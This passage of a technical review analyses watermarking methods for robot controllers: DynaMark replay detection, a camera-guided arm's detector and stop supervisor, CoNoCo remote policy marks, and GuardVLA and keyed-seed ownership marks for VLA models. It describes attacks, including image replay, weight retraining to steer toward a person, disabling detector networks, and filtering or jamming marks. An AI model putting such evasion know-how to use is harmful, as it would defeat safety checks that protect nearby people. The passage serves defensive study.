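The first two terms penalize strong signals and poor control, and the third rewards the policy for reaching a firm verdict. The reward is the same whether the verdict is right or wrong, so this term alone does not discourage false alarms.

The first test used a linear emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller. Halfway through each run, the attacker began replaying old position readings and reversing every command to the machine. Aftabi and colleagues also trained policies with parts of the reward removed, which shows the trade-off. In the table, deviations from the normal path are scaled so that the deviation under the full reward is 1.

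| Reward used in training | Deviation in normal operation | Average delay before the first alarm | Steps under attack that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for signal strength only | 0.06 | 34 steps | 4.7% |
| All three terms | 1 | 1 step | 69% |
| Firm verdicts only | 99 | 0 steps | 99.8% |

DynaMark did better than two signals of fixed strength, but Aftabi and colleagues had set these at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the strengths DynaMark used, so one was almost bound to be too weak and the other too strong. When they tried a wide range of fixed strengths, DynaMark was close to the best compromise. On this linear machine, its main benefit may be that nobody has to find that compromise by hand.

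The second test simulated a mass on a nonlinear spring, with extreme disturbances more common than under a normal distribution. The policy kept the signal weak in normal operation and strengthened it after the replay began, and the belief soon reached 1. A fixed signal with DynaMark's average strength degraded control more. Aftabi and colleagues proved that a signal of limited strength keeps the average squared deviation bounded if the control loop already damps small errors. They do not apply that proof to this system, and rely instead on the fact that no simulated run went out of control.

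For the hardware test, they used a stepper motor with control software similar to that of a 3D printer. They trained the policy on an emulator built from the motor's recorded behaviour and then ran it on the real motor. After a replay began, the belief reached 1 within five samples. The test shows that the method can run on a real device with communication delays and uneven timing, but they describe only one replay on the motor, which is not enough to estimate a detection rate. They compared DynaMark with rival methods only on the emulator.

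The attacker in these tests can intercept and reverse commands but does not use the secret signal they may contain. An attacker who intercepted the commands after the signal was added could produce matching false readings, as described above. To prevent this, a plant would have to add the signal close to the motor or encrypt the connection.

### A camera-guided robot arm

None of these equations applies directly to camera images. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, whose authors include all four from DynaMark, replaces the known dynamics with a learned model. The experimenters simulated a UR5, a common industrial arm, which had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. Thirty times a second, its neural network controller received a colour and depth image and 18 numbers, including the joint positions and velocities and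 the target's position, and output three numbers between −1 and 1 that determined the next movement. The experimenters assumed that an attacker could replace the images but could not alter the joint measurements or observe the secret signal.

Each image contains 120 × 160 × 4 = 76,800 values. A separate neural network, the encoder, reduces them to 64 numbers called the latent state. A second network replaces the plant equation. It predicts the next latent state from the current one and the command, which includes the secret signal, and repeats this for four steps, using each prediction as input to the next. The experimenters trained both networks on normal runs with and without the signal, but not on replays.

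After four steps, the detector subtracts the predicted latent states from those of the images that actually arrived. This gives 4 × 64 = 256 differences. It scales them using separate normal runs, so that their usual spread is known. A replay widens the spread:

replay spread = normal spread + **B**(**Σ**′ + **Σ**)**B**ᵀ

**Σ** and **Σ**′ are the variances of the current and the recorded secret signals, and **B** measures how strongly commands affect the predicted latent states. This is the many-dimensional version of the increase from 0.04 to 0.06 in the earlier example.

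The detector's belief that a replay is under way starts at 0.01. After each group of four images, the detector compares how likely the differences are under the normal spread and under the wider one. If they are ten times as likely under a replay each time, the belief rises to 0.09 after the first group, 0.50 after the second and 0.91 after the third, ignoring uncertainty about when the attack began. A DynaMark policy uses the belief and the latent state to set the signal's standard deviation for each of the three outputs, up to a limit of 0.3. Training also reduced the policy's reward whenever the robot came too close to the human arm.

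To stage a replay, the experimenters started two runs from matching states and then sent the images from one run to the controller of the other. The robot kept moving, but its controller was responding to a different scene. In 29 of 30 runs, the belief crossed the alarm threshold only after the replay started, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining run, it crossed both before and after.

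It also crossed the threshold in 6 of 30 runs without any attack. With so few runs, the actual false positive rate could be from about 8 to 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If someone attacked one task in 1,000, a rate of 20 per cent would mean about 200 false alarms for each real attack, which is too many for a working robot.

With the signal switched off, no replay crossed the threshold. The experimenters take this as support for the signal's role, but the formula above makes the result inevitable. If both signals are zero, the replay spread equals the normal spread, so the belief stays at 0.01 whatever the images show. A more useful comparison would be with a detector that estimates the joint positions from the image and checks them against the trusted joint sensors. If the arm is visible to the camera, such a detector might expose many replays without a secret signal.

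The designers limited the signal and penalised deviations in training, but the study gives no figures for how much the watermark worsened control, such as how often the robot still reached its target or how much longer it took.

### Stopping without the camera

When the belief stays above 0.9 for a set number of updates, a supervisor disconnects the neural network and brings the arm to a stop. It ignores the camera and starts from the trusted measurement of the arm's velocity *v*, which it reduces at every step:

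*v*[t+1] = (1 − Δt·*K*)·*v*[t]

Δt is the time between steps, and *K* determines how hard the arm brakes. If each step removed a tenth of the remaining speed, about 4 per cent of the initial speed would be left after one second.

In a separate set of 30 replays, the arm came within 3 centimetres of the human arm 20 times without the supervisor and never with it. With the supervisor, the reported minimum clearance rose from 2.3 to 12.2 centimetres. Two of the 30 stops happened before the attack began.

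The delay limits how much protection this gives. Without the supervisor, the arm's mean speed at the end of the runs was 0.14 metres a second. At that speed it would travel 17 centimetres in 1.23 seconds, so if a replay started when a person was closer than that, the arm could hit them before the supervisor reacted. The designers leave to future work tests on a physical robot and the question of what happens if the person keeps moving after the robot has stopped. Stopping is a sensible response for an arm on a bench, but a vehicle in traffic would need a different fallback.

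### What a learned model gives up

Satchidanandan and Kumar's theorem limits what any dishonest sensor can do without being caught. The vision study has no equivalent theorem. Its researchers derive an approximate spread for the differences under a replay, assuming that the recorded commands were close to the current ones, the signal's effect is roughly linear, and the prediction errors don't depend on the signal. They state that neither the training penalty nor the supervisor provides a formal safety guarantee.

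Part of the loss comes from prediction errors. With known dynamics and an honest sensor, *r* contains only the disturbance and the secret signal. A learned model adds its own errors, which may be larger in a scene unlike its training data. In the earlier example, errors with a variance of 0.02 would raise the variance from 0.04 to 0.06 and make honest readings indistinguishable from a replay. The checker could tolerate more variance, but would then need more readings or a stronger signal. The designers expect better predictions to reduce the false alarms.

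The encoder also loses information, so the detector cannot distinguish between images that it reduces to the same 64 numbers. Nobody has shown that such images are always equally safe to act on.

Even with a perfect model, some tampering could go undetected, because the secret signal moves the robot and not the person. For plants with several readings, Satchidanandan and Kumar's main theorem requires that the actuators' signals can push the readings in every direction. A camera image of a shared workspace doesn't meet this condition. An attacker who could edit live images might erase the person but leave the robot arm, which would still show the right response to the signal, so the edited images could pass the check. The experimenters tested only replays, in which the whole image is old.

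### Honest sensors and altered weights

Suppose an intruder retrains the robot's network so that it steers towards the human arm, and leaves the camera alone. The network now outputs a harmful command *u*′ instead of *u*. The actuator adds the secret value as usual, and the equipment receives *u*′ + *φ*. The checker subtracts the effect of the command that the network issued, so for the one-reading plant

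*r*[t+1] = *z*[t+1] − *a*·*z*[t] − *b*·*u*′[t] = *b*·*φ*[t] + *w*[t+1].

The result is the same as for the approved network. With the numbers used earlier, the correlation is still 0.01 and the variance 0.05. The camera detector has the same weakness, because it bases its prediction on whatever command the robot received. If the images are genuine, they will match the prediction even as the arm moves towards the person. Unlike the marks that identify a robot policy from its movement, the secret signal shows only that the readings respond to the commands, not which network issued those commands.

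The operator could close this gap by having the checker calculate *u* from the reported readings with an approved copy of the network. Altering the network would then add *b*·(*u*′ − *u*) to *r*. If the alteration shifted every command by 0.2, the average of *r*² would rise from 0.05 to 0.09. But the second computer described earlier can compare the two commands directly, and the disturbance doesn't affect that comparison. A signature check at start-up would also reveal the altered file, though neither method would detect a replay. An operator worried about both attacks therefore needs to check both the model and the sensors.

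The camera detector also gives the intruder more networks to attack. If the intruder replaced the encoder and the predictor with networks that always output the same 64 numbers, the differences would always be zero and the detector would miss every replay. If the intruder changed the DynaMark policy to always choose a signal of zero strength, the belief would stay at 0.01. The plant's operators would have to sign and check these three networks as carefully as the controller.

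## Identifying a robot policy from its movement

The owner of a robot policy may suspect that a competitor's robot is running a copy of it. If the robot works in a warehouse or on a public road, the owner can film it but can't send it inputs or read its weights. The owner can't check for the earliest robot policy watermarks in this situation, because doing so requires controlling what the policy observes.

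Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, watermarked a policy for CartPole, a standard exercise in which software pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. About once every ten training episodes, they switched the policy to a secret environment with four observations outside the normal range, such as a cart position of 5 when the limit is 4.8. These observations repeat in a loop, and the policy must respond to them by pushing right, left, right, left. One wrong push ends the episode. The watermarked policy scored the maximum of 500 in both environments. Three policies without the watermark also scored 500 on the ordinary task but averaged at most 2.81 in the secret environment.

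That gap is less convincing than it looks, because the loop needs only four decisions with two options each. An unrelated policy that always takes the same action for the same observation has a one in 16 chance of matching all four, and would then score 500 too. A longer loop would make such a match less likely but take longer to train.

*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) presents Colored Noise Coherency (CoNoCo), a method for an auditor who can only watch the robot move. The paper also describes a 2021 scheme by Kangjie Chen and others in which the policy takes secret actions in certain "safe states". That scheme requires access to the policy's internal state.

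### Noise with a key

Many policies trained by reinforcement learning don't output one fixed command. They output an average and a spread, and the software draws the command at random:

*a*[k] = μ(*o*[k]) + σ(*o*[k])·ε[k]

Here *k* counts the calls to the policy, *o* is the observation, μ is the average command and σ is the spread. The term ε is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. During training, this "exploration noise" makes the robot try variations on what it already does.

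CoNoCo replaces ε with a sequence *W* that the owner can regenerate from a secret key, which consists of a seed and a frequency band. The software uses the seed to generate random numbers *X*, filters them to keep only frequencies in that band, and rescales the result to a variance of 1. A robot with several commands gets a separate sequence for each.

The owner chooses the band in cycles per second (Hz), but the filter works in cycles per policy call, and the owner may not know how often a customer's robot will call the policy. Suppose the band is 3 to 4 Hz and the robot could make anywhere from 16 to 25 calls a second. The filter then has to let through frequencies from 3/25 = 0.12 to 4/16 = 0.25 cycles per call. On a robot that makes 20 calls a second, that range corresponds to oscillations from 2.4 to 5 Hz, which includes the whole band.

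Filtering doesn't change the distribution of a single noise value, because a weighted sum of independent normal numbers is also normal. A very simple filter shows this:

*W*[k] = (*X*[k] − *X*[k−1]) / √2

The mean is 0 and the variance is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the same as for ordinary noise. But *X*[k] also appears in the next value, *W*[k+1], with the opposite sign, so neighbouring values have a correlation of −0.5. An unusually high value tends to be followed by a low one. CoNoCo's filter produces a different pattern of correlations, but it also links each command to earlier ones.

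Amir and colleagues conclude that the policy's actions have the same distribution as before for any given observation. This doesn't quite follow once the robot is moving, because each observation includes the robot's speed, which depends on earlier pushes. With the simple filter, a robot going faster than usual has probably just had a strong push, so its next noise value is more likely to be negative. Amir and colleagues acknowledge the correlation over time and rely on experiments to show that it does no harm. They also cite earlier work in which correlated noise often improved control.

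### Comparing the noise with the movement

The auditor regenerates *W* from the key and compares it with the robot's speed, estimated from the recording. The two will not look alike, because the robot's motors, mass and friction change the signal on the way. CoNoCo therefore compares them one frequency at a time, using a measure called spectral coherency:

*C*(*f*) = *S*_WG(*f*) / √(*S*_WW(*f*) · *S*_GG(*f*))

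*G* is the measured movement. *S*_WW and *S*_GG are the power of *W* and *G* at frequency *f*, and *S*_WG measures how consistently the two signals oscillate together. The size of *C* ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means the signals have no linear relationship.

Suppose the robot's mechanics multiply oscillations at one frequency by *h* and delay them by a fixed time. The top of the fraction then grows by a factor of *h*. *S*_GG grows by *h*², so the bottom also grows by *h*, and the two cancel. The delay changes the phase of *C* but not its size. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know the robot's weight, or whether the policy controls torque or speed.

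The recording also contains the robot's purposeful movement and measurement errors. The signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) is the power of the mark at a given frequency divided by the power of everything else. Amir and colleagues show that

|*C*|² = SINR / (SINR + 1).

If the mark has as much power as everything else, the ratio is 1 and |*C*|² is 0.5, so |*C*| is about 0.71. If the mark has a tenth of that power, |*C*|² is 0.09 and |*C*| is about 0.30.

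The software estimates these values by cutting the recording into segments and averaging over them. Unrelated signals also match slightly by chance, and with *n* independent segments their |*C*|² averages about 1/*n*. With ten segments, this chance value is 0.1, as high as the true value for a mark with a ratio of 0.1. Detecting a weak mark therefore requires a long recording.

### Finding the policy's clock

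The auditor doesn't know exactly how often the robot calls its policy. The software tries a list of candidate rates *s*, stretches *W* to match the camera's frame rate for each one, and keeps the best result:

score = maxₛ [average of |*C*(*f*; *s*)| over the secret band and all measured directions of movement]

The candidate call rates have to be close together. If a robot makes 20 calls a second and the auditor assumes 20.2, the regenerated noise is off by half a second after 50 seconds, which is one and a half cycles of a 3 Hz oscillation. Trying many rates also gives an unmarked robot more chances to score well by luck, so the auditor has to use the same search when setting a pass mark.

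The basic method also assumes that the recording starts when the policy does. For cameras that start recording later, Amir and colleagues add a step that estimates the missing time from the phases of the two signals. In simulations, the basic method failed quickly as the missing time grew, while the extended method stayed close to perfect. These tests used data from the robot's own sensors, so they don't show how well the added step works on video.

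### Tests on one real robot and three simulated ones

The real robot was a RoboMaster, a small wheeled platform that had to drive to random targets. Amir and colleagues ran 40 replications, each with one watermarked run and one unwatermarked run. Each run lasted 50 seconds, or about 1,000 policy calls, and a multi-camera motion-capture system tracked the robot.

They also ran 100 replications on each of three simulated tasks: navigating, balancing a pole on a cart, and controlling a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. These runs also took about 1,000 policy calls. For the video tests, software estimated speeds from the simulator's rendered images.

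No other method was designed for remote detection, so Amir and colleagues adapted three from related uses. They tuned all four methods, including their own, by hand, mostly on a simulated version of the wheeled robot's task.

| Method | How it marks the robot's actions | Detection with the right key | Detection with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNoCo | Keyed noise in a secret band | Near-perfect in simulation, among the best on the real robot | Fails, as it should |
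| Multi-Sine Wave | A sum of sine waves at secret frequencies | High | Often succeeds |
| Correlation-Based | A secret random sequence | Poor | Mostly fails |
| Tournament-Based, adapted from the SynthID text watermark | A keyed contest between several possible actions | Poor | Mostly fails |

The rival methods did better in the simulated version of the wheeled robot's task than on the real robot. Amir and colleagues report these results in curves and words, without a table of detection rates. In their appendices, they measure CoNoCo's detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a marked run scores higher than an unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In most environments, the AUC stopped improving once CoNoCo had data from roughly 1,000 policy calls.

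For wrong keys, the paper reports "anonymity", which is 1 minus the AUC. The ideal value is 0.5, although the paper states that higher is better. An anonymity of 1 would mean that marked runs always scored lower than unmarked ones, which would let an outsider recognise the mark as easily as if marked runs always scored higher.

The watermark didn't noticeably lower the reward, which measures how well the robot does the task. But the unmarked policy it was compared with also adds random noise to its commands. Engineers often turn this noise off after training and always send the average command. The comparison doesn't show how much reward a customer would lose by leaving the noise on.

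The number of runs also limits how precisely the tests can measure the false positive rate. Even if none of the 40 unmarked runs on the real robot had triggered the detector, the true rate could be as high as 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For 100 runs, the upper limit is 3 per cent. Amir and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare autonomous vehicles with a database of certified signatures. With 1,000 signatures and a false positive rate of 3 per cent, each recording would match about 30 wrong signatures.

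An auditor could get much stronger evidence from a single recording by also scoring it with 9,999 random keys for the same band. If the robot carries no mark, the owner's key is as likely as any other to score highest, which is a one in 10,000 chance.

### Still cameras and steady robots

Amir and colleagues give CCTV footage as their main example of remote evidence, but on their project page they show the mark being detected on a real robot only with motion capture. Their video results come from simulation. In all the tests, the camera or tracking system stayed still and had a full view of the robot. The record would have gaps if the robot passed behind shelves or its body blocked the view of a limb, a problem they leave to future work.

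Other tests suggest that moderate faults in the recording have little effect on detection. It still worked when 200 frames were missing at random (20 per cent of the frames in two of the tasks and 5 per cent in HalfCheetah), and when the timing was much more irregular than they measured on the real robot. When they projected the motion-capture data onto a tilted plane to imitate a badly placed camera, detection got worse only at angles above 60 degrees in both directions.

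CoNoCo doesn't work with a deterministic policy, which always gives the same command for the same observation and so has no noise to replace. A policy with very little noise is also a problem, because the noise level σ sets the strength of the mark. Amir and colleagues tested this by making a simulated robot drive among eight obstacles, which left it less room to vary its path, and still reported strong detection.

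Coherency also assumes that the robot responds to commands in the same way throughout the recording. If a robot arm picks up a heavy load halfway through, its movement at one frequency may start to lag by an extra half cycle. The second half of the recording then cancels the first, and the average for that frequency falls to zero even though the mark is present all along. A sudden change in σ instead spreads some of the mark's power outside the band. Averaging over several joints helps if some respond more steadily than others, and the owner can choose a band in which the robot's response is stable.

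### Can someone filter the mark out?

A user who wants to hide the policy's origin might try to remove the mark from the commands before they reach the motors. Amir and colleagues first tested adding random noise to every command. HalfCheetah's mark was still identifiable when the noise overwhelmed the policy's own actions. On the pole-balancing task, a small amount of noise badly reduced both detection and performance, so hiding the mark this way would have ruined the policy.

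Adding ordinary noise is an inefficient way to hide a narrow-band mark. At 20 policy calls a second, the noise spreads over all frequencies from 0 to 10 Hz. If the mark occupies 1 Hz of that range, the user has to add noise with ten times the mark's total power to match it inside the band. But a narrow band also makes the mark easier to remove with a filter that blocks only those frequencies.

Amir and colleagues accept that a skilled user might find the secret band by studying the robot's commands over a long period. They argue that filtering it out would also remove part of the policy's own movement and make the robot worse at its job. To show this, they filtered the band out of an artificial signal that had 60 per cent of its content there, and the distortion reached 37.5 per cent.

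Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*. They added a sine wave between 1 and 2 Hz to the commands of two large robot models doing simulated arm tasks. Before filtering, they could detect the mark from a single episode 82 per cent of the time for one model and 95 per cent for the other, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. A filter aimed at the mark's frequencies reduced these detection rates to 17 and 18 per cent. Filters aimed at other frequencies left the mark intact.

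| | Amir and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | Random noise spread over a band | Sine wave between 1 and 2 Hz |
| Commands | Artificial signal, with 60% of its content in the band | Commands from two robot models, 300 episodes in all |
| Detection after filtering | Lower score, no detection rate given | 17% and 18% of single episodes |
| Change to the commands | Distortion of 37.5% | About 0.06 per command value |
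| Effect on the robot's task | Not measured | Not measured, but the change was far smaller than those that harmed performance in other tests |

Neither test is conclusive for CoNoCo. Liu and colleagues used a sine wave, whose sharp peaks in the spectrum make it easier to find than noise spread over a band. They were also arguing for their own method, which hides the mark in the random seed a model uses to generate its actions. Amir and colleagues used the right kind of mark but chose a signal that made filtering unusually harmful.

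Their advice to owners also weakens their argument. They recommend choosing a band outside the frequencies of the robot's normal movement to reduce interference. They estimate that filtering out the band completely causes distortion equal to the share of the policy's movement inside it. The table below applies this estimate to a mark with a tenth of the power of the policy's movement, ignoring measurement errors.

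| Share of the policy's movement in the band | SINR | \|*C*\|² | Distortion from removing the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.91 | 1% |

A mark that is easier to detect can be removed with less harm to the robot's performance. An owner who expects a determined opponent could place the mark in a frequency band that the robot needs for its task, but the auditor would then need longer recordings. Testing this would require filtering the commands of a robot marked with CoNoCo, then measuring the detection rate and how often the robot completes its task.

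Amir and colleagues are right that nobody can cancel the mark exactly without the key, since that would require predicting each random value. They show that a jamming signal generated from a different seed adds to the power in the band instead of reducing it. But jamming still makes the mark harder to detect, because detection depends on the ratio of the mark to everything else, and jamming lowers that ratio. Amir and colleagues also concede that a user might remove the mark by training a new policy to imitate the old one, although this would take a lot of data and the imitation might perform worse.

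### The right policy with the wrong weights

In CoNoCo, Amir and colleagues add the mark to the noise while the policy is running, and they can do this with any suitable policy that is already trained. The network itself carries no mark, so a thief who copies only the weights and runs them with an ordinary random number generator gets an unmarked policy.

To protect against this, the owner has to deliver the network and the noise generator as a sealed package. The package also has to protect the key. Amir and colleagues assume that the user doesn't have the key, but the software on the user's robot needs either the seed or the finished sequence to produce the marked noise.

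Detecting the mark is good evidence that the robot is running the owner's package. After an accident, this could help investigators establish whose software was in control, even if the robot's logs were missing or altered. Dynamic watermarking would not help here, because it tests the sensor readings and doesn't identify the policy.

Detecting the mark doesn't show that the network's weights are unchanged. Suppose the mark and everything else in the band have equal power, so |*C*|² is 0.50. An intruder retrains the network to steer towards people but leaves the noise generator alone. If the new behaviour raises the other power in the band by 20 per cent, |*C*|² falls to 0.45. A worn tyre or an uneven floor could have the same effect, so the auditor would have no reason to suspect the weights. If the new behaviour happens mostly at other frequencies, |*C*|² may not change at all.

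This limits the proposed use in safety certification. A regulator who films a delivery robot and finds a certified signature knows which company's package is running, but not whether that package still contains the approved network. The company could issue a new key with each version to help identify robots that have missed an update. But if an intruder edited the weights of the latest version, the key would stay the same, so the regulator would also need a signed model file and attestation from the robot.

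## Ownership marks for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and outputs commands for a robot. A vision network turns the images into numbers, and a small network called a projector converts these into a form that a language model can process along with the instruction. An action head then produces a chunk of commands for the next several steps. Developers usually start from a large model trained on images and text and fine-tune it on recorded robot demonstrations.

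Two designs from 2026 watermark vision-language-action (VLA) models. GuardVLA embeds its mark by changing the weights, and the owner needs access to a suspect model's internals to find it. The keyed latent method leaves the weights unchanged and marks the random numbers from which some VLA models generate their actions.

### Training on images with a hidden message

Most trigger sets teach a network to give wrong answers to secret inputs, but a robot's wrong answer could be a dangerous movement. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid this in GuardVLA by teaching the model only correct actions. They hide a message in the training images instead. Software adds a faint pattern to every image **x**, depending on the image and a secret six-bit message *m*:

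**x**ₛ = **x** + *E*(*m*, **x**)

Training the model for its normal task on these altered images slightly changes how it processes images. To detect that change, the developer trains two comparison models in the same way: a clean model on the original images, and a noise model on images with other, randomly chosen messages. The noise model is included so that the detector has to recognise the owner's message and not just any alteration.

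The detector consists of a trigger projector and a classifier. In training, the trigger projector processes the same unaltered images inside all three models. The loss is

*L* = *L*꜀ₗₛ + λ·max(0, *d*(clean, noise) − *d*(clean, marked) + 0.5).

*L*꜀ₗₛ penalises the classifier's errors, *d* is the distance between two models' projector outputs after scaling, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is zero only when the marked model's outputs are at least 0.5 further from the clean model's outputs than the noise model's outputs are.

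To check a suspect model, the owner first confirms that it can still do its tasks. The owner then replaces its projector with the trigger projector and its action head with the classifier, and runs it on ordinary images. For each image, the classifier outputs the probability that the model carries the mark. The average over many images is the watermark confidence.

### GuardVLA's results

The experimenters used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) describes it as having 130 tasks, with 50 demonstrations each. The table gives percentages for an unmarked model, then for the marked one, on four suites of ten tasks each.

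| | Spatial | Goal | Object | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, task success | 99.6 → 96.8 | 96.6 → 96.2 | 98.2 → 99.4 | 94.4 → 91.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, confidence | 0.01 → 100.00 | 0.00 → 99.72 | 0.60 → 100.00 | 0.00 → 99.99 |
| VLA-Adapter, task success | 95.2 → 95.4 | 97.2 → 96.8 | 98.6 → 98.4 | 89.8 → 93.4 |
| VLA-Adapter, confidence | 0.12 → 99.94 | 0.50 → 99.85 | 0.04 → 100.00 | 0.01 → 99.90 |
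| π0.5, task success | 97.4 → 99.0 | 96.8 → 96.0 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 90.8 → 94.2 |

For π0.5, Sun and colleagues give a single confidence figure for all four suites, which was 0.03 per cent for the unmarked model and 99.85 per cent for the marked one. They marked this model by slightly warping the images instead of hiding bits in them. No noise model scored above 0.42 per cent.

The largest drop in task success was on OpenVLA-OFT's Spatial suite, where the marked model failed 16 of 500 attempts and the unmarked model failed 2. That difference is more than chance would explain, but the mark may not be the cause. The unmarked models were official releases that other people had trained, and in a separate test on the same suite, an unmarked OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.2 per cent of attempts, slightly below the marked model's 96.8 per cent.

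In two tests, the experimenters fine-tuned a model that had been marked on LIBERO-10. In the first, they trained it on the Spatial tasks, and its success rate rose to about 99 per cent. In the second, they retrained it on LIBERO-10 with one camera view instead of two, and its success rate ended at 85 to 87 per cent. Confidence stayed close to 100 per cent throughout both tests.

Sun and colleagues also tried to remove the mark from a model with a success rate of 96.8 per cent. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits reduced its success rate to 86.4 per cent, and fine-tuning it against the detector reduced the rate to 86.6 per cent. Detection confidence stayed at 100 per cent in both cases. The fine-tuning gave removing the mark a hundredth of the weight it gave the robot's task, and they report no results for a stronger setting.

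### What the classifier has learned

A detector trained on three models can learn to tell those three apart without learning what the hidden message does. This happened when Sun and colleagues tried a classifier without a trigger projector. It classified an officially released, unmarked model as marked with 98 per cent confidence. With the trigger projector, that confidence fell to 0.01 per cent, but a test on one unmarked model from outside the training set is not enough to establish a false positive rate.

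Their formula for the rate doesn't solve this. It sets the threshold from scores of the clean and noise models, and its margin of error shrinks as the number of scores grows. A suite with 10 tasks, 50 attempts per task and 10 readings per attempt gives 5,000 scores per model, or 10,000 in total, which makes the margin about 1.4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. But the scores are repeated readings of two models, so they can't show how a third company's model would score.

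A better test would be to train a second model separately with the same message and several more with other messages, then run the existing detector on all of them. If the detector responds to the message, only the second model should score high.

The same problem allows false ownership claims. Someone with access to a competitor's unmarked model could label it "marked" and train a projector and classifier to recognise it. Training these parts took 14 minutes in the published run. An owner should therefore publish a dated commitment to the detector before releasing the model, as with a trigger set. GuardVLA's published procedure does not include this step.

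### Getting inside the accused model

GuardVLA requires the accused firm to let the owner insert a projector between its vision network and its language model, though the firm doesn't have to hand over its weights. Sun and colleagues cite *StarVLA* (2026) as evidence that this is feasible, because it is an open-source codebase in which researchers can swap the main network and the action head independently. This shows that the engineering is possible, but not that a firm accused of theft would build such an interface for its accuser.

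A dishonest firm could also switch models behind the interface, running the stolen one for the task test and one without the watermark for the watermark test. The owner would then see a working robot and a watermark confidence near zero. The owner's projector may also be incompatible if the firm has replaced the vision network.

A court could avoid these problems by giving the whole model to an independent expert. The expert could then also look for a mark in the weights, or compare the two sets of weights directly. Many VLA models start from the same public base, so the expert would have to compare only what each developer had changed from that base. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) classes GuardVLA as "gray-box", between a white-box and a black-box check, and its evidence as "benchmark-scale".

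Even so, the owner has a reason to look inside the model. When Sun and colleagues compared models' outputs on chosen inputs, an unmarked model had a similarity score of 0.998, against 1 for the marked model itself. Two robots that both put a bowl on a plate move in much the same way, so their movements alone are weak evidence of copying.

### A key in the starting noise

π0.5 generates actions by flow matching. It draws a list of random numbers **z**, called the seed, and moves it step by step towards a chunk of commands that suits the images and instruction. Liu and colleagues replace some of these seeds with

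**z**′ = √(1 − β²)·**z** + β**r**.

The owner's software generates **r** from a secret key, a public episode number and the chunk's position in the episode. The strength β lies between 0 and 1. In the experiments, the software marked at most five chunks per episode, at positions that also depended on the key.

The new seed has the same distribution as an ordinary one. Each value in **z** and **r** comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A weighted sum of independent normal values is also normal, its mean is 0, and its variance is

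(1 − β²) × 1 + β² × 1 = 1.

The values in **z**′ are also independent of one another, so someone without the key can't recognise a marked seed. This result is stronger than the one for CoNoCo's noise, where each value depends on earlier ones.

The proof assumes that the service never reuses an episode number. Liu and colleagues set β to 1, which makes the marked seed identical to **r**, so a user who could repeat an episode number with the same images would get the same commands twice from a marked chunk but different commands from an unmarked one. They also mention "four Gaussian tones" between 1 and 2 Hz when describing their experiments. If **r** consisted of tones, its values would depend on one another and the proof would fail, but their formula for **r** generates each value separately, which fits the proof.

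### Recovering the seed from the commands

The owner can record only the commands that reach the robot. π0.5 outputs 32 channels, but LIBERO's arm uses seven of them, and running the generator backwards would require the other 25. When Liu and colleagues tried this with the missing channels filled in correctly, they could distinguish marked chunks from unmarked ones with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. With secret random values in those channels, the AUC fell to 0.51.

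Their verifier searches forwards instead. It guesses a seed, runs the owner's copy of the model on the same images and instruction, and compares the result with the recorded commands **y**. It then adjusts the guess to minimise

‖*g*(*P*(*F*(**z**))) − **y**‖² / 2σ² + λ‖**z**‖² / 2.

*F* is the model, *P* keeps only the channels the robot uses, and *g* is any later processing, such as smoothing. σ sets how closely the commands must match, and λ penalises implausibly large seeds. This search gave an AUC of 0.78 per chunk, without any assumption about the missing channels. The owner needs the images and episode numbers as well as the commands, so this check requires more cooperation than filming the robot.

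The verifier multiplies the recovered seed by **r**, value by value, and adds the products to get a score. It repeats this with 32 wrong keys to estimate the scores expected by chance, then adds the scores from several rollouts (complete attempts at a task).

Suppose a chunk has 10 steps and 32 channels, so the seed has 320 values, and β is 0.3. If the verifier recovers the seed perfectly, dividing the sum by the length of **r** gives

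score = √(1 − β²)·(**r**·**z**)/‖**r**‖ + β‖**r**‖.

The first term averages zero. The length of **r** is about √320 ≈ 17.9, so the expected score with the right key is 0.3 × 17.9 ≈ 5.4. With a wrong key, the score averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. A threshold with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would therefore catch 99.9 per cent of marked chunks.

If the verifier could recover only the 70 values for the seven channels in use, the expected score would drop to 0.3 × √70 ≈ 2.5, and the same threshold would detect about 58 per cent of marked chunks. Adding the scores of 16 chunks would raise the expected score to 10 standard deviations, because the expected score grows 16-fold and the standard deviation only fourfold.

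With β at 1, five perfectly recovered chunks of this size would score 40. Real recovery is much less complete. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the correct key scored about 2.4 per rollout on average, so the owner needs several rollouts.

### Detection, smoothing and jitter

Liu and colleagues tested π0.5 and LingBot-VA, a "world-action model" that first predicts how the scene will change and then computes the commands. They used LIBERO-10 and RoboTwin, a simulated suite for two-armed robots. Detection rates are for 16 rollouts at a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent. All figures are percentages.

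| | LingBot-VA, LIBERO-10 | LingBot-VA, RoboTwin | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success, unmarked → marked | 94 → 96 | 57 → 53 | 96 → 96 | 50 → 57 |
| Detection without attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average detection under standard attacks | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Detection after fine-tuning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Detection after removing 30% of weights | 100 | 100 | 100 | 56 |

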